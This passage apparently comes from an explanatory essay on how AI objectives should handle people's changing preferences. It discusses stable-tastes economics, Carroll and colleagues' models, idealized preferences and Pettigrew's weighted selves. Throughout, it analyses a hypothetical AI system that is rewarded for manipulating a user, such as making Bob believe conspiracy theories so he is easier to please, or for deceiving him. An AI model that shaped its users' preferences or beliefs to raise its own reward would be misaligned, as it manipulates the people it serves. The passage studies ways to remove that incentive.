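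A critic in Mises Daily objects that the theory rules out changes in taste by definition, because it reclassifies every one of them as a change in consumption capital. The objection has some merit, since a theorist who finds no measurable cause can always suppose that a hidden one has changed. But the music and heroin models do make specific predictions, such as that a tax will reduce the use of beneficially addictive goods more than the use of harmfully addictive ones.

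Stigler and Becker say that the stability of tastes can't be proved directly. They defend it as the more productive assumption for economists, who would otherwise attribute a change in behaviour to taste and stop looking for causes. That is a good reason for a scientist studying purchases to keep looking for explanations in prices and incomes. The argument gives much less support to a developer who has to decide whether a system may change Bob, because a model can predict his behaviour well and still be wrong about what is good for him.

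Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, explains that the problem persists because tastes are intractable, yet economists need them both to explain choices and to evaluate outcomes. The stable-tastes theory makes choices easier to explain by attributing change to capital rather than tastes, but evaluating outcomes still relies on a utility function that nobody observes. Carroll and colleagues add that simplicity has a drawback when an AI system interacts with people, because standard objectives are likely to reward the system for influencing people in ways the model leaves out.

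### Higher-order and idealized preferences as the target

Other proposals look for a fixed target in preferences that people would endorse on reflection. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first request was a preference about which of her later preferences should count. An assistant that always follows her latest instruction can't help her keep to her plan, as she first asked it to.

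Idealized versions replace the person's actual judgment with a better-informed one. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Ideal observer theory in ethics appeals to a judge who is fully informed, impartial and calm. In a DR-MDP, either proposal becomes a privileged reward, which evaluates every step with the same $\theta^*$. The system then gains nothing from making Bob easier to please, because the reward no longer depends on his actual approval.

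The proposal works best when two selves disagree only about facts. One utility function could produce all of Bob's scores. Suppose showing him the conspiracy material is worth 100 if the conspiracy is real and −100 if it isn't, and leaving him uninformed is worth −100 if it is real and 10 if it isn't. Natural Bob is certain the conspiracy is false, and influenced Bob is certain it is real, which gives the four numbers in the original table. If the conspiracy is in fact false, natural Bob's scores are the ones based on correct beliefs, and the system should do nothing. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of judging every step by correct beliefs, which also removes the incentive to deceive. That won't settle Diana's case, because tired Diana may know everything that energized Diana knows.

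Finding $\theta^*$ is harder when the disagreement isn't factual. One approach is to record ordinary choices and correct them for bias. This requires a model of how people err, and Carroll and colleagues cite a proof that no method can in general infer both biases and preferences from behaviour. The alternative is to ask people under ideal conditions, but some versions of ideal observer theory require omniscience, so nobody can supply the labels under those versions. There may also be no unique $\theta^*$. Nadia might reach different settled views depending on which books she read first, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that each person has a single true reward function.

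Higher-order preferences can change too. After his conversion, Bob may sincerely want to remain someone who wants conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that reward functions can directly evaluate a change from one $\theta$ to another. Natural Bob could then object to becoming influenced Bob, but influenced Bob could equally object to changing back. They would disagree about which changes are legitimate, and someone would again have to choose whose judgment to use. Even a correct $\theta^*$ would have to be used carefully, because pursuing a set of preferences can destroy them, as Derek's ambition to be a poet shows.

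Giving each self a weight avoids having to find a single ideal one. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people making decisions for their changing selves should use a weighted average of those selves' scores. If natural Bob has weight $w$ and influenced Bob $1-w$, each step of doing nothing is worth $110w-100$ and each step of showing conspiracies is worth $100-200w$. Doing nothing is better if $w$ exceeds $200/310$, about 65%. The average is a fixed reward that doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the system gains nothing by changing Bob. But the threshold depends on the relative scale of the two Bobs' scores. If influenced Bob's scores were a tenth as large, doing nothing would be better once natural Bob's weight exceeded about 15%.
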